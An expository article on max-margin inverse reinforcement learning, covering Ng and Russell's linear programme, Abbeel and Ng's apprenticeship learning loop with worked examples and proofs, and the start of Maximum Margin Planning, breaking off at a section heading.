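# Max-Margin Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the Problem of Scaling the Margin

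## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and the first use of a margin (2000)

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, a demonstrator, called the expert, performs the task, and the algorithm has to find a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour.

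Inferring a reward from behaviour is attractive because rewards are hard to write by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving, where a designer would have to list every behaviour that matters and then decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Copying the expert's actions avoids the list, but Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how it responds, can make a learned rule for choosing actions useless, while the reward behind the rule still applies.

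Max-margin IRL is a family of methods that look for a reward under which the expert scores better than the alternatives by some margin. The idea starts with Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), and its best-known early form is in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). In 2006, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich made the required margin depend on how far an alternative departs from what the expert did.

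### States, policies and feature expectations

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. Each state s carries a reward R(s). A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as a reward now. A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state, and its value is the discounted total of reward that it collects on average:

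V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Many IRL methods assume that the reward is linear, R(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of features of the state, for instance a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead, and w is a list of weights. The discounted total of each feature that a policy collects on average makes up its feature expectations, μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]. Since the weights stay the same at every step, they come out of the sum:

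V(π) = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

Everything a policy does over an endless future thus shrinks to one number per feature, and a higher w·μ means a better policy.

As a toy example, an agent moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with γ = 0.5. It has two actions, left and right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Each cell has its own feature, which equals 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise, so the weights are the rewards of the three cells. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always goes right spends one step in cell 1, one step in cell 2, discounted to 0.5, and all later steps in cell 3, which add up to 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. Its feature expectations are (1, 0.5, 0.5). An agent that starts in cell 1 and always goes left never leaves that cell, so its feature expectations are (2, 0, 0). If only cell 3 has a reward,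 of 1, the first policy has value 0.5 and the second has value 0.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Suppose the expert always goes right. The rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 5), (1, 1, 2) and (0, 0.9, 1) for the three cells all explain this behaviour, though in the fourth the expert likes the middle cell nearly as much as the last one. The reward (0, 0, 0) also explains it, because every policy is then equally good.

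The same ambiguity as in the corridor arises in every Markov decision process. The zero reward makes every policy optimal. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policies are optimal, and neither does adding a constant c to every state's reward, which adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. Martin's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add reward shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a promising state and deducts it when the agent leaves. For this reason, Arora and Doshi advise against judging an IRL method by how closely its reward matches the true one numerically. They prefer to measure how much value the learned reward's policy loses under the true reward.

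Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Whether the last cell is worth 1 or 5 makes no difference to an agent that has to walk this corridor. But the difference between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.9, 1) can matter a good deal if the corridor changes, for example if someone puts an obstacle with a small penalty for crossing in front of cell 3. Data from the old corridor is equally consistent with both rewards.

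### The condition for an optimal expert

Ng and Russell first worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. Assume that the learner knows the expert's action in every state, and relabel the actions so that the expert's is always a1. Write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, in which row i holds the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes a in state i. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

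(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where the inequality has to hold in every state.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. R is the column of rewards. The matrix (I − γP_a1)⁻¹, with I the identity matrix, equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an expert who starts in state i. Multiplying it by R therefore gives the expert's value from each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) obtains the same values by solving V = R + γP_a1V, in which a state's value is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the expert's next state. Multiplying these values by P_a1 − P_a gives the expected value of the next state after the expert's action minus its expected value after action a, assuming the expert's policy is followed from then on.

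Checking one-step deviations from a policy is enough because, by Bellman's optimality principle, if none of them improves the return from any state, longer deviations cannot improve it either. The reward of the current state drops out of the comparison because the agent collects it whichever action it takes, as the proof in Oh's robotics lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows. The relabelling is only a convenience, since *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same condition for any deterministic policy, with the policy's own transition matrix in place of P_a1.

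In the corridor, the visit matrix has the rows (1, 0.5, 0.5), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2), and the condition comes to three inequalities, one per cell:

- Cell 1: −R₁ + 0.5R₂ + 0.5R₃ ≥ 0
- Cell 2: −R₁ − 0.5R₂ + 1.5R₃ ≥ 0
- Cell 3: −R₂ + R₃ ≥ 0

All five rewards from the previous subsection satisfy the theorem's inequalities. The theorem is useful because these inequalities are linear in R. The set of acceptable rewards therefore has flat sides, and a standard solver can quickly search it for the best reward once "best" is defined.

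### The linear programme

Ng and Russell's answer was to choose

maximise Σ_s min over a ≠ a1 of [(P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to the optimality condition above and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s.

In each state, the minimum selects the alternative that comes closest to the expert's action, so the sum adds up the gaps between the expert's action and the second-best one. This is the first use of a margin in IRL. The penalty ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute rewards. It tends to push small rewards to zero, so that only a few states keep a nonzero reward, and λ sets its strength. The bound R_max is needed because doubling every reward doubles every gap. Without it, the gaps could grow without limit and the programme would have no solution.

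With R_max = 1, the programme for the corridor is easy to solve by hand. The three gaps add up to 3R₃ − R₂ − 2R₁, and each reward is nonzero only if the absolute value of its coefficient in this sum exceeds λ.

| λ | Reward for cells 1, 2, 3 | Gaps in cells 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 1, 3, 2 |
| between 1 and 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.5, 2.5, 1 |
| between 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 1 |
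| above 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The expert behaved the same way in all four rows. Only λ changed, and the demonstration gives no evidence about what λ should be. No setting of λ produces the reward (0, 0.9, 1), although an expert with that reward would walk the corridor in the same way. Zhu and colleagues prove that a threshold like the 3 in the last row exists in general, above which the zero reward is selected. They suggest setting λ slightly below it to get the simplest reward that is still of some use. This is sensible for someone who has reason to expect a simple reward, but it doesn't show that the expert's reward is simple.

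Ng and Russell prove the optimality condition as a theorem, but in the abstract of *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* they call the rules for picking one reward out of the acceptable set "natural heuristics". The preferences for a wide gap and a sparse reward are both heuristics in this sense. According to The Gradient, they also note that other useful heuristics may exist. So Ng and Russell had already partly conceded the objection that the largest margin is an arbitrary choice when they introduced the method.

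Their experiments were small. One used a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from square to square, with the true reward in a single square. The estimated reward became simpler as λ rose. This was the ideal case for a method that prefers sparse rewards, so it could hardly have exposed a bad choice of heuristic. Another experiment used the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

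Zhu and colleagues have since run the programme on a larger, 16-by-16 board, where each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction. They gave it the optimal policy for all 256 squares, with λ = 2 and R_max = 100. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 means the same direction, and a random reward would score about 0), and the policy it produced matched the expert's action in 94% of squares. The constraints force the expert's action to be at least as good as any other in every square, so the remaining 6% should be ties, apart from rounding. The method has always been fast enough on small problems, and here the solver took 1.65 seconds.

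### The margin of a support vector machine

The word "margin" comes from another part of machine learning. If a sheet of paper has crosses on one side and circles on the other, with some white space between them, many straight lines separate the two sets. A support vector machine picks the line that runs down the middle of the widest empty strip between them, and the width of that strip is the margin. A line in the middle of a wide strip will probably still separate the sets if the points actually lie slightly away from where they were plotted.

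Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this picture to IRL. For each state and each alternative action, the row (P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ gives a point in space. A nonzero reward R makes the expert optimal exactly when all these points lie on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to R (some may lie on the plane itself). If the origin is inside the cloud of points, no such plane exists, and only the zero reward can explain the expert. If it is on the cloud's edge, some nonzero reward works, but none makes the expert's policy strictly better than the alternatives. If it is outside, infinitely many planes work, and a support vector machine can choose one, with the origin as the second set of points.

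Rescaling comes up here too, since multiplying R by ten doesn't move the plane. Komanduru and Honorio deal with it by requiring every gap to be at least 1 and then making ‖R‖₁ as small as possible. For the corridor this gives (−0.5, 0, 1), with gaps of 1, 2 and 1. This reward comes from the same walk as those in the table but differs from them because the two methods treat the gaps differently. Ng and Russell add the gaps up, so a large gap in one cell can make up for a tiny one in another, while a support vector machine maximises the smallest gap. Relative to ‖R‖₁, the smallest gap is about 0.67 for (−0.5, 0, 1) and at most 0.5 for the rewards in the table.

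This matters when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, because an error in the estimate can turn a tiny gap negative. Komanduru and Honorio tested it on random problems, thirty with five states and five actions and thirty with seven of each. They fitted rewards to the estimated probabilities and then checked whether the expert's policy was optimal under the true ones. Given enough samples, their version succeeded in almost every trial, while the linear programme of 2000 succeeded far less often. The test favours their method somewhat. They used only problems in which some reward makes the expert strictly best, which their guarantee assumes, and they set γ to 0.1, so future rewards hardly counted. They also do not state what λ they gave the linear programme, and the corridor shows how much the result can depend on that choice. Still, the linear programme's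 weakness is real and follows from the sum in its objective.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, lists Ng and Russell's paper under maximum margin methods, which is loosely correct. Later formulations are closer to the support vector machine. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits Ng and Russell with the inequalities, but its own version requires the expert's action to beat each alternative by a margin of 1, with a penalty for any shortfall.

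### From a known policy to demonstrations

So far the learner has known the expert's action in every state, but a human driver supplies only a finite set of trajectories, which are records of the states visited and the actions taken. Many problems also have too many states to list. Ng and Russell's paper contains two more algorithms for these situations, and both replace the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features.

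The algorithm for large state spaces still assumes a known policy, but it checks the optimality condition only at a sample of states. With few features, there may be no weights that make the expert optimal everywhere, so Ng and Russell soften the condition. According to Martin's slides, a negative gap is allowed but counts double in the objective.

The algorithm for trajectories compares whole policies rather than single actions. It estimates the expert's value by averaging over the demonstrations, starts with one randomly chosen rival policy, and finds the weights w, within a bound, that maximise the expert's lead, w·μ(expert) − w·μ(rival). Then it runs ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list of rivals, and repeats. In the corridor, suppose the first rival always goes left. The difference in feature expectations is (−1, 0.5,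 0.5), so with weights between −1 and 1 the algorithm picks (−1, 1, 1). Those weights treat cells 2 and 3 alike, so a policy that shuttles between them scores the same as the expert, who settles in cell 3. The shuttling policy may well be the next rival added, and the weights would then have to change for the expert to score higher.

The loop does not need a list of all possible policies, which would be impractically long, because each round produces the rival policy that the current weights favour most. However, each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step. Abbeel and Ng kept the loop in 2004 and changed the rule for choosing the weights.

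## Abbeel and Ng's algorithm: a reward under which the expert beats every policy found so far (2004)

Abbeel and Ng look for a policy that does about as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, even if the learner never finds out what that reward is. This is a more modest goal than recovering the reward, and they call it apprenticeship learning. The learner knows how the environment responds to actions, has a list of features, and can watch the expert. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is linear in the features, R*(s) = w*·φ(s), with every feature between 0 and 1. The absolute values of the weights in w* add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. The expert tries to maximise this reward but doesn't have to succeed.

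### The loop

The learner first estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the discounted feature totals of the demonstrations. It then goes through four steps:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations, μ_0.
2. Find the weights w and the number t that solve: maximise t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_j + t for every policy j found so far, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.
3. Stop if t ≤ ε, where ε is a small tolerance that the user chooses in advance.
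4. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s) by reinforcement learning, add its feature expectations to the list, and go back to step 2.

The number t is the margin, the expert's lead over the strongest rival on the list. The length of the weight vector, ‖w‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Limiting this length makes step 2 a quadratic programme, whereas Ng and Russell could use a linear programme because they bounded each weight separately. The quadratic programme is still easy to solve. Abbeel and Ng point out that a support vector machine solves the same problem, with the expert's point on one side and the rivals' points on the other.

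We can run the loop on the corridor from the previous section, again starting with a rival that always goes left. In round 1, the weights point from the rival's feature expectations, (2, 0, 0), to the expert's, (1, 0.5, 0.5), which gives (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41) and t = 1.22. Cells 2 and 3 again have equal weights, so the planner may return the shuttling policy, with feature expectations (1, 0.67, 0.33). In round 2, the weights become (−0.15, −0.62, 0.77), with t = 0.23. The middle cell now has a negative weight, and the best policy is to go right and stay there, as the expert does. Once this policy joins the list of rivals, no weights can put the expert ahead of all of them, so t is 0 in round 3 and the loop stops.

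### Mixtures, and a second meaning of the margin

An agent can mix two policies by flipping a weighted coin once, before it starts, and following the chosen policy from then on. If it chooses the first with probability λ, the mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average λμ_1 + (1 − λ)μ_2. On a plot with one axis per feature, the mixtures of two policies form the line segment between their points, and the mixtures of three policies fill a triangle.

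The largest t in step 2 is also the distance from the expert's point to the nearest mixture of the policies on the list. If w is the arrow of length 1 pointing from that mixture towards the expert, no policy on the list scores higher than the mixture, because mixing in a little of a higher-scoring policy would bring the mixture closer to the expert. The expert's lead is therefore the whole distance, and no other w of length 1 can give a bigger lead over the nearest mixture. A small margin thus means that some mixture of the policies on the list collects nearly the same features as the expert.

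### Why matching the features is enough

Suppose a policy π has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, so that ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε. Then, for any weights w that the assumptions allow,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which is at most 1. The left side is the difference in value between the policy and the expert. It is at most ε for every admissible w, including the unknown true w*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as a practical way around the ambiguity of rewards, since the learner no longer has to identify w*.

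When the loop stops, it has a list of policies, and Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to use it. One is to compute the mixture of policies nearest to the expert, which matches the expert to within ε on every admissible reward. The other is to let a person look at the policies and choose one. For every admissible w, at least one policy on the list is no more than ε worse than the expert, but which one depends on w, so the person has to recognise good behaviour. With k features, they have to examine at most k + 1 policies, because any mixture of more can be rewritten as a mixture of k + 1 of them.

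A mixture follows one policy for a whole run and may follow a different one on the next. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, use a theorem by Syed, Bowling and Schapire to convert a mixture into a single policy that randomises at each step and has the same feature expectations. Its probability of taking an action in a state is the mixture's discounted count of that action there, divided by the mixture's discounted count of visits to the state. For example, suppose a mixture gives equal weight to always going right and always going left in the corridor. Always going right spends 1 discounted step in cell 1 and always going left spends 2, so the converted policy goes right from cell 1 with probability 1/3. In the other cells it always goes right. Choosing left or right with equal probability at every step would give different discounted totals.

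### The projection version and a three-policy example

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, which they call the projection method. It replaces the quadratic programme in step 2 with a short formula. Instead of searching all mixtures of the policies on the list, it keeps a single mixture with feature expectations μ̄. When a new policy with feature expectations μ_new arrives, the method draws the line from μ̄ to μ_new and moves to the point on it that is closest to the expert:

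μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ_new − μ̄), where α = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖₂²

The new weights are w = μ_E − μ̄, and t is the length of this vector. Abbeel and Ng still needed a quadratic programme at the end to find the mixture, but Zahavy and colleagues avoid this by updating the mixture's probabilities along with μ̄.

A small constructed example shows how the two versions differ. It has two features and three available policies, with feature expectations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expert's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5). Both versions start from (0, 0), and the planner returns (1, 0) if (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie.

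| Round | Newest policy | Max-margin weights | Max-margin t | Projection point μ̄ | Projection weights | Projection t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.707 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | any two equal weights, at least 0 | 0 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.224 |
| 4 | (1, 0) again | finished | finished | (0.41, 0.34) | (0.09, 0.16) | 0.186 |

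The max-margin version finishes in three rounds with an even mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which matches the expert exactly. The projection version needs 13 rounds to get t below 0.1. It starts with the policy (0, 0), which isn't part of the correct mixture, and it can shrink that policy's share but never remove it. The share is still 30% in round 3 and 25% in round 4.

Zahavy and colleagues found a remedy by recognising the projection method as a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function over a region. Each round solves a linear problem over the region, which here means finding the best policy for a given reward, and then moves part of the way towards the solution. A known variant allows "away steps", which move directly away from the worst point in the current mixture. In the example, an away step moves from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.42,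 0.56), cuts the share of (0, 0) from 30% to 2%, and brings the distance down to 0.1 in round 4. Zahavy and colleagues prove that with away steps the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). In their tests on a 5-by-5 gridworld and a driving simulator, the version with away steps converged clearly faster.

### A margin that shrinks to zero

No reward makes the expert in this example strictly best. The expert's point lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its score is the average of theirs, and an average can't be higher than both numbers. The expert can at most tie for best, which happens when the two weights are equal and not negative. The zero reward produces such a tie, and the max-margin version could correctly return it in round 3.

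In the corridor, by contrast, many rewards make the expert strictly best, and the loop had found one by round 2. It still ended with a margin of 0. The margin always falls to about 0 when the loop succeeds, because the loop stops when some mixture of policies is nearly indistinguishable from the expert, and no reward can then put the expert far ahead of every policy on the list. Ng and Russell's linear programme favoured rewards with a wide gap. Here the margin isn't a property of a reward that the algorithm recovers, but a guide to the search for policies, showing which features the expert still collects in different amounts from the known policies.

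The weights are easier to understand in this light. In the projection version, w is by definition the expert's features minus the current mixture's features, so it's a correction rather than a preference. The table shows what this means. In round 3 the first feature has twice the weight of the second, and in round 4 the second has nearly twice the weight of the first. The expert didn't change between the rounds. The mixture had been short of one feature and was then short of the other. (The corrections also depend on the units in which someone measures each feature.)

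Abbeel and Ng say in their abstract that the algorithm "may never recover" the expert's reward function, and they guarantee only that the features will match. In the corridor, an expert whose true reward is (0, 0.9, 1) would produce exactly the same run, even though that expert likes the middle cell and the weights in round 2 penalise it. The mistake does no harm as long as the corridor stays the same, but the guarantee does not extend to a changed corridor, so the algorithm gives little assurance to someone who wants to use the reward elsewhere.

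Syed and Schapire observe in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". Suppose the expert in the example is clumsy and collects only (0.25, 0.25), while the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), so the expert's value is 0.25. The first policy that the loop finds is (1, 0), with value 0.5, twice the expert's. But the loop continues until it can match the expert, and the final mixture uses the idle policy (0, 0) half of the time, which brings the value back down to 0.25. Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic successor removes this limit if the user knows which features are good and which are bad. A person who inspects the policies found may also avoid the problem by choosing (1, 0).

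### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations

The guarantee would be of little use if the loop could run for ever. Abbeel and Ng's first theorem rules this out. With k features, both versions reach t ≤ ε after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor". The number of states doesn't appear, although it does affect how long each round takes.

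The proof rests on one geometric step. Let the weights point from the current mixture μ̄ to the expert. Some policy or mixture can reach the expert's point, so the best policy for these weights scores at least as high as the expert. Its point is therefore at least as far from μ̄ in the direction of the weights as the expert's point is, though it may also be far off to the side. The line from μ̄ to the new point still makes an angle of less than 90° with the direction to the expert, so it passes closer to the expert than μ̄ is.

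How much closer depends on how far off to the side the new point is. Each feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two points are more than √k/(1 − γ) apart, and basic trigonometry gives

new distance ≤ d · √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²d²)

(The paper's lemma uses a looser bound of k/(1 − γ) on the distance, but the proof of the theorem uses √k/(1 − γ).) In round 3 of the example, the new policy is 1 unit forward and 0.5 to the side, and the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.224. In round 4, the new policy is only 0.45 forward and 0.67 to the side, and the distance falls only to 0.186. Progress slows as the distance d shrinks. But while d is above ε, every round shrinks it by at least a fixed factor, and the number of rounds this takes to bring d from √k/(1 − γ) down to ε gives the theorem's bound. The same bound covers the max-margin version, because it chooses the nearest of all the mixtures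 on its list and so gets at least as close in each round as a move along this one line would. Zahavy and colleagues remove the logarithm from the bound by treating the projection method as Frank–Wolfe.

The second theorem is about demonstrations. It guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is no more than ε below the expert's, provided that the number of demonstrated trajectories is

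m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof splits the tolerance ε equally between estimating μ_E and matching that estimate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. With this many trajectories, it implies that every estimated feature expectation is, with high probability, within ε/(2√k) of its true value, so the whole estimate is within ε/2 of μ_E. The loop runs until it finds a policy whose feature expectations are within ε/2 of the estimate.

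With 64 features and γ = 0.99, so that no policy can have a value above 100, the theorem requires about 100,000 demonstrations for an error of at most 10 with 95% confidence. Syed and Schapire's bound for their own algorithm has no factor of k outside the logarithm, and they believe, citing a communication from Abbeel, that the same analysis applies to the projection method. This would reduce the number to about 14,000 if all other errors were negligible. Neither number is a good guide to practice, because both bounds have to cover the worst case.

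Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. If the true reward isn't quite linear in the features, the resulting loss is proportional to the largest error in any state. Stopping each demonstration after finitely many steps adds a small error. An imperfect planner is a bigger concern because the proof relies on the planner's policy scoring at least as high as the expert under the current reward. Ambainis and Lim (2025) analyse this case in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, as a step towards a quantum version. Their bound on the number of rounds has ε² − ε_RL in the denominator, where ε is the tolerance and ε_RL is the planner's error. For a tolerance of 0.1, the planner's error must be below 0.01, and the bound grows without limit as the error approaches that value.

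### When the margin stays above zero

The geometric step assumes that some mixture can reach the expert's point, but an estimate from a few demonstrations may lie outside the set of reachable points. Suppose the expert in the three-policy example was lucky during the demonstrations, and the estimate came out as (0.6, 0.6) rather than (0.5, 0.5). No mixture of the three policies gets closer to this estimate than 0.141. The max-margin version would find all three policies, arrive at equal weights, and then keep receiving policies it already has, while t stayed at 0.141.

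Under those weights the expert beats every policy by a clear margin, which is what max-margin IRL looks for, but the margin consists entirely of sampling error. Abbeel and Ng deal with this in the longer version of their proof by showing that the loop converges to a small ball around the estimate, just large enough to contain a reachable point. Zahavy and colleagues add that α has to stay between 0 and 1 in the projection version, since otherwise the method could leave the set of real mixtures.

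More data would fix the sampling error, but it wouldn't help if the expert can do something that the learner can't. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's AI control writing, describes w as a classifier for telling the expert apart from the learner's policies. Later work on adversarial imitation also uses this description. In the post's example, a person plays a video game and sometimes collects a star, which the learning agent can't do. Stars then separate the two perfectly, so w may put its weight on stars. The agent spends its time trying to collect them and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score. Christiano suggests that the human player look at the learned weights and stop collecting stars.

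This failure is more worrying than the sampling error because nothing in the algorithm reveals it. The margin t might stop shrinking because of too little data, a weak planner or an ability that only the expert has, and its value doesn't show which.

The post also makes the stronger claim that the method will never do better than the expert and will copy every quirk that the features can measure. This is true of the mixture, to within the tolerance ε, but not of a policy that a person picks from the list, as the example of the clumsy expert showed.

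### The gridworld experiments

Abbeel and Ng's first experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 squares. The agent could try to move in four directions, but each attempt had a 30% chance of failing and resulting in a random move. They divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 squares, called macrocells, and gave each block one feature, equal to 1 when the agent was inside it. Each block had a 10% chance of a positive reward, so on average about six of the 64 had one. The discount factor was 0.99, and the expert followed an optimal policy.

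In the first comparison, the learner knew μ_E exactly. Over 30 rounds, averaged over 40 runs, the two versions approached the expert's feature expectations at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly ahead. So the projection version's slow finish in the three-policy example doesn't mean it is slower in general. Thirty rounds is also far below the theorem's bound, in which the factor k/((1 − γ)²ε²) alone is 6,400 for the tolerance of 10 used above.

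The second comparison tested the algorithm against three ways of imitating the expert directly, using from 1 to 100,000 demonstrations. One copied the expert's action in every square the expert had visited in the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere. The other two applied one rule throughout each block, either choosing each action as often as the expert did there or always taking the expert's most common action. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the direct methods needed. It needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which blocks had a reward. The two block rules did not reach the expert's level even with 100,000 demonstrations, because a good route requires different actions in different squares of the same block.

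The gap is large partly because the board has 16,384 squares, and copying the expert's actions square by square requires demonstrations in most of them. The algorithm has to estimate only 64 numbers. Unlike the direct methods, it was also given an exact model of how the board responds to each action, and features that matched the blocks in which the true reward was constant. The experiment is good evidence that this knowledge can replace many demonstrations, but weaker evidence about tasks where nobody has it.

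The scoring also helped, because Abbeel and Ng reported the value of the best policy on the final list. They could identify this policy because they had written the true reward themselves. In a real application the reward is unknown, so a user would have to rely on the mixture or on their own judgement.

### Five ways to drive

The second set of experiments used a driving simulator with no true reward. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second on a three-lane motorway, faster than all the other cars. Its five actions are steering to each of the three lanes and driving off the road on the left or the right. Since it can't brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Of the 15 features, five describe the car's lateral position and ten describe its distance to the nearest car in its lane.

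One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles. Some styles were deliberately bad, to test whether the algorithm would learn the demonstrated style or just drive sensibly. The loop ran for 30 rounds per style, and Abbeel and Ng then chose a policy by inspection.

| Style | Time in collision, driver | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer lanes further to the right | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
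| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road only to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty: drive off-road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng conclude that the algorithm could qualitatively mimic every style, and the collision figures support this. The match is looser for lanes. The nasty driver spent 47% of the time in each of the middle and right lanes, while the learned policy spent 32% in the middle and 58% in the right. The guarantee concerns all the features together, though the lane difference may not matter to someone who cares only about collisions.

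These results rest on a single two-minute trajectory per style, far less than the second theorem requires. A person also chose each policy from the list, and Abbeel and Ng don't report how good the other policies were, so it's hard to know how much of the resemblance came from the algorithm and how much from that choice. They also give no score on a true reward, because nobody wrote one down.

Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory guarantees nothing about them. The signs in the table are as expected, and the driver who ignores other cars gets a collision weight close to zero. But the weights don't reliably show what the driver prefers. In the "right lane nasty" style, the driver spent 71% of the time off the road on the right and 29% in the right lane, yet the right lane has a slightly higher weight (0.059) than driving off-road on the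 right (0.056). The learned policy still spends 73% of its time off the road, presumably because of the nine features whose weights Abbeel and Ng left out of the paper.

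## Maximum margin planning: a margin that grows with the difference from the expert (2006)

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learns from an expert's demonstrations in one environment and returns policies for that same environment. A field robot crosses new ground on every trip, so its designers want it to learn from good routes on some maps and find good routes on others. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) developed a method for this problem in *Maximum Margin Planning* (MMP).

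The software of such a robot often has two parts. A perception system turns sensor readings into descriptions of the ground, such as its slope or the density of vegetation. A planner then looks for the route with the lowest total cost across a cost map, a grid in which every square has a cost for crossing it. (A cost is a negative reward.) Engineers usually set these costs by hand, adjusting the numbers and watching how the robot behaves. MMP instead learns the costs from demonstrated routes.

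Each training example is a map with its features, a start, a goal and the expert's route between them. The same weights w must work for all the maps, so what the learner learns about a feature on one map applies to the others. For a route y, f(y) is the total of the features along it, and the route's score is w·f(y). When actions have uncertain results, y is a policy and f(y) is an expected total, like μ(π) in the earlier sections.

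### A separate margin for each alternative

In the 2004 algorithm, the expert had to beat every rival by the same amount t. MMP uses a dissimilarity function L, which gives each alternative route its own margin:

w·f(expert) ≥ w·f(y) + L(y) for every route y

A simple choice for L(y) is the number of squares on y that the expert didn't visit. A route with one such square has to score at least 1 below the expert's route, and a route with fifty at least 50 below. L can't be negative, and it has to be a sum of amounts for each state and action so that a planner can treat it like a reward. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results after smoothing the count so that squares close to the expert's route added less. This choice can distort the learned reward, as the next section explains.

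The idea comes from structured prediction, a branch of machine learning that predicts many connected labels at once, such as the letters of a handwritten word. A five-letter word has almost 12 million possible readings, and a reading with one wrong letter is much better than one with five. In *Max-Margin Markov Networks*, Taskar, Guestrin and Koller therefore made the required margin proportional to the number of wrong letters. In *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables* (2005), Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues extended this to other measures of error. They also proposed an alternative that keeps the margin at 1 and penalizes violations by worse answers more heavily, partly because a scaled margin can make the learner concentrate on answers that are badly wrong but already score far below the correct one. MMP uses the scaled margin and applies it to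 routes instead of words.

### The quadratic programme

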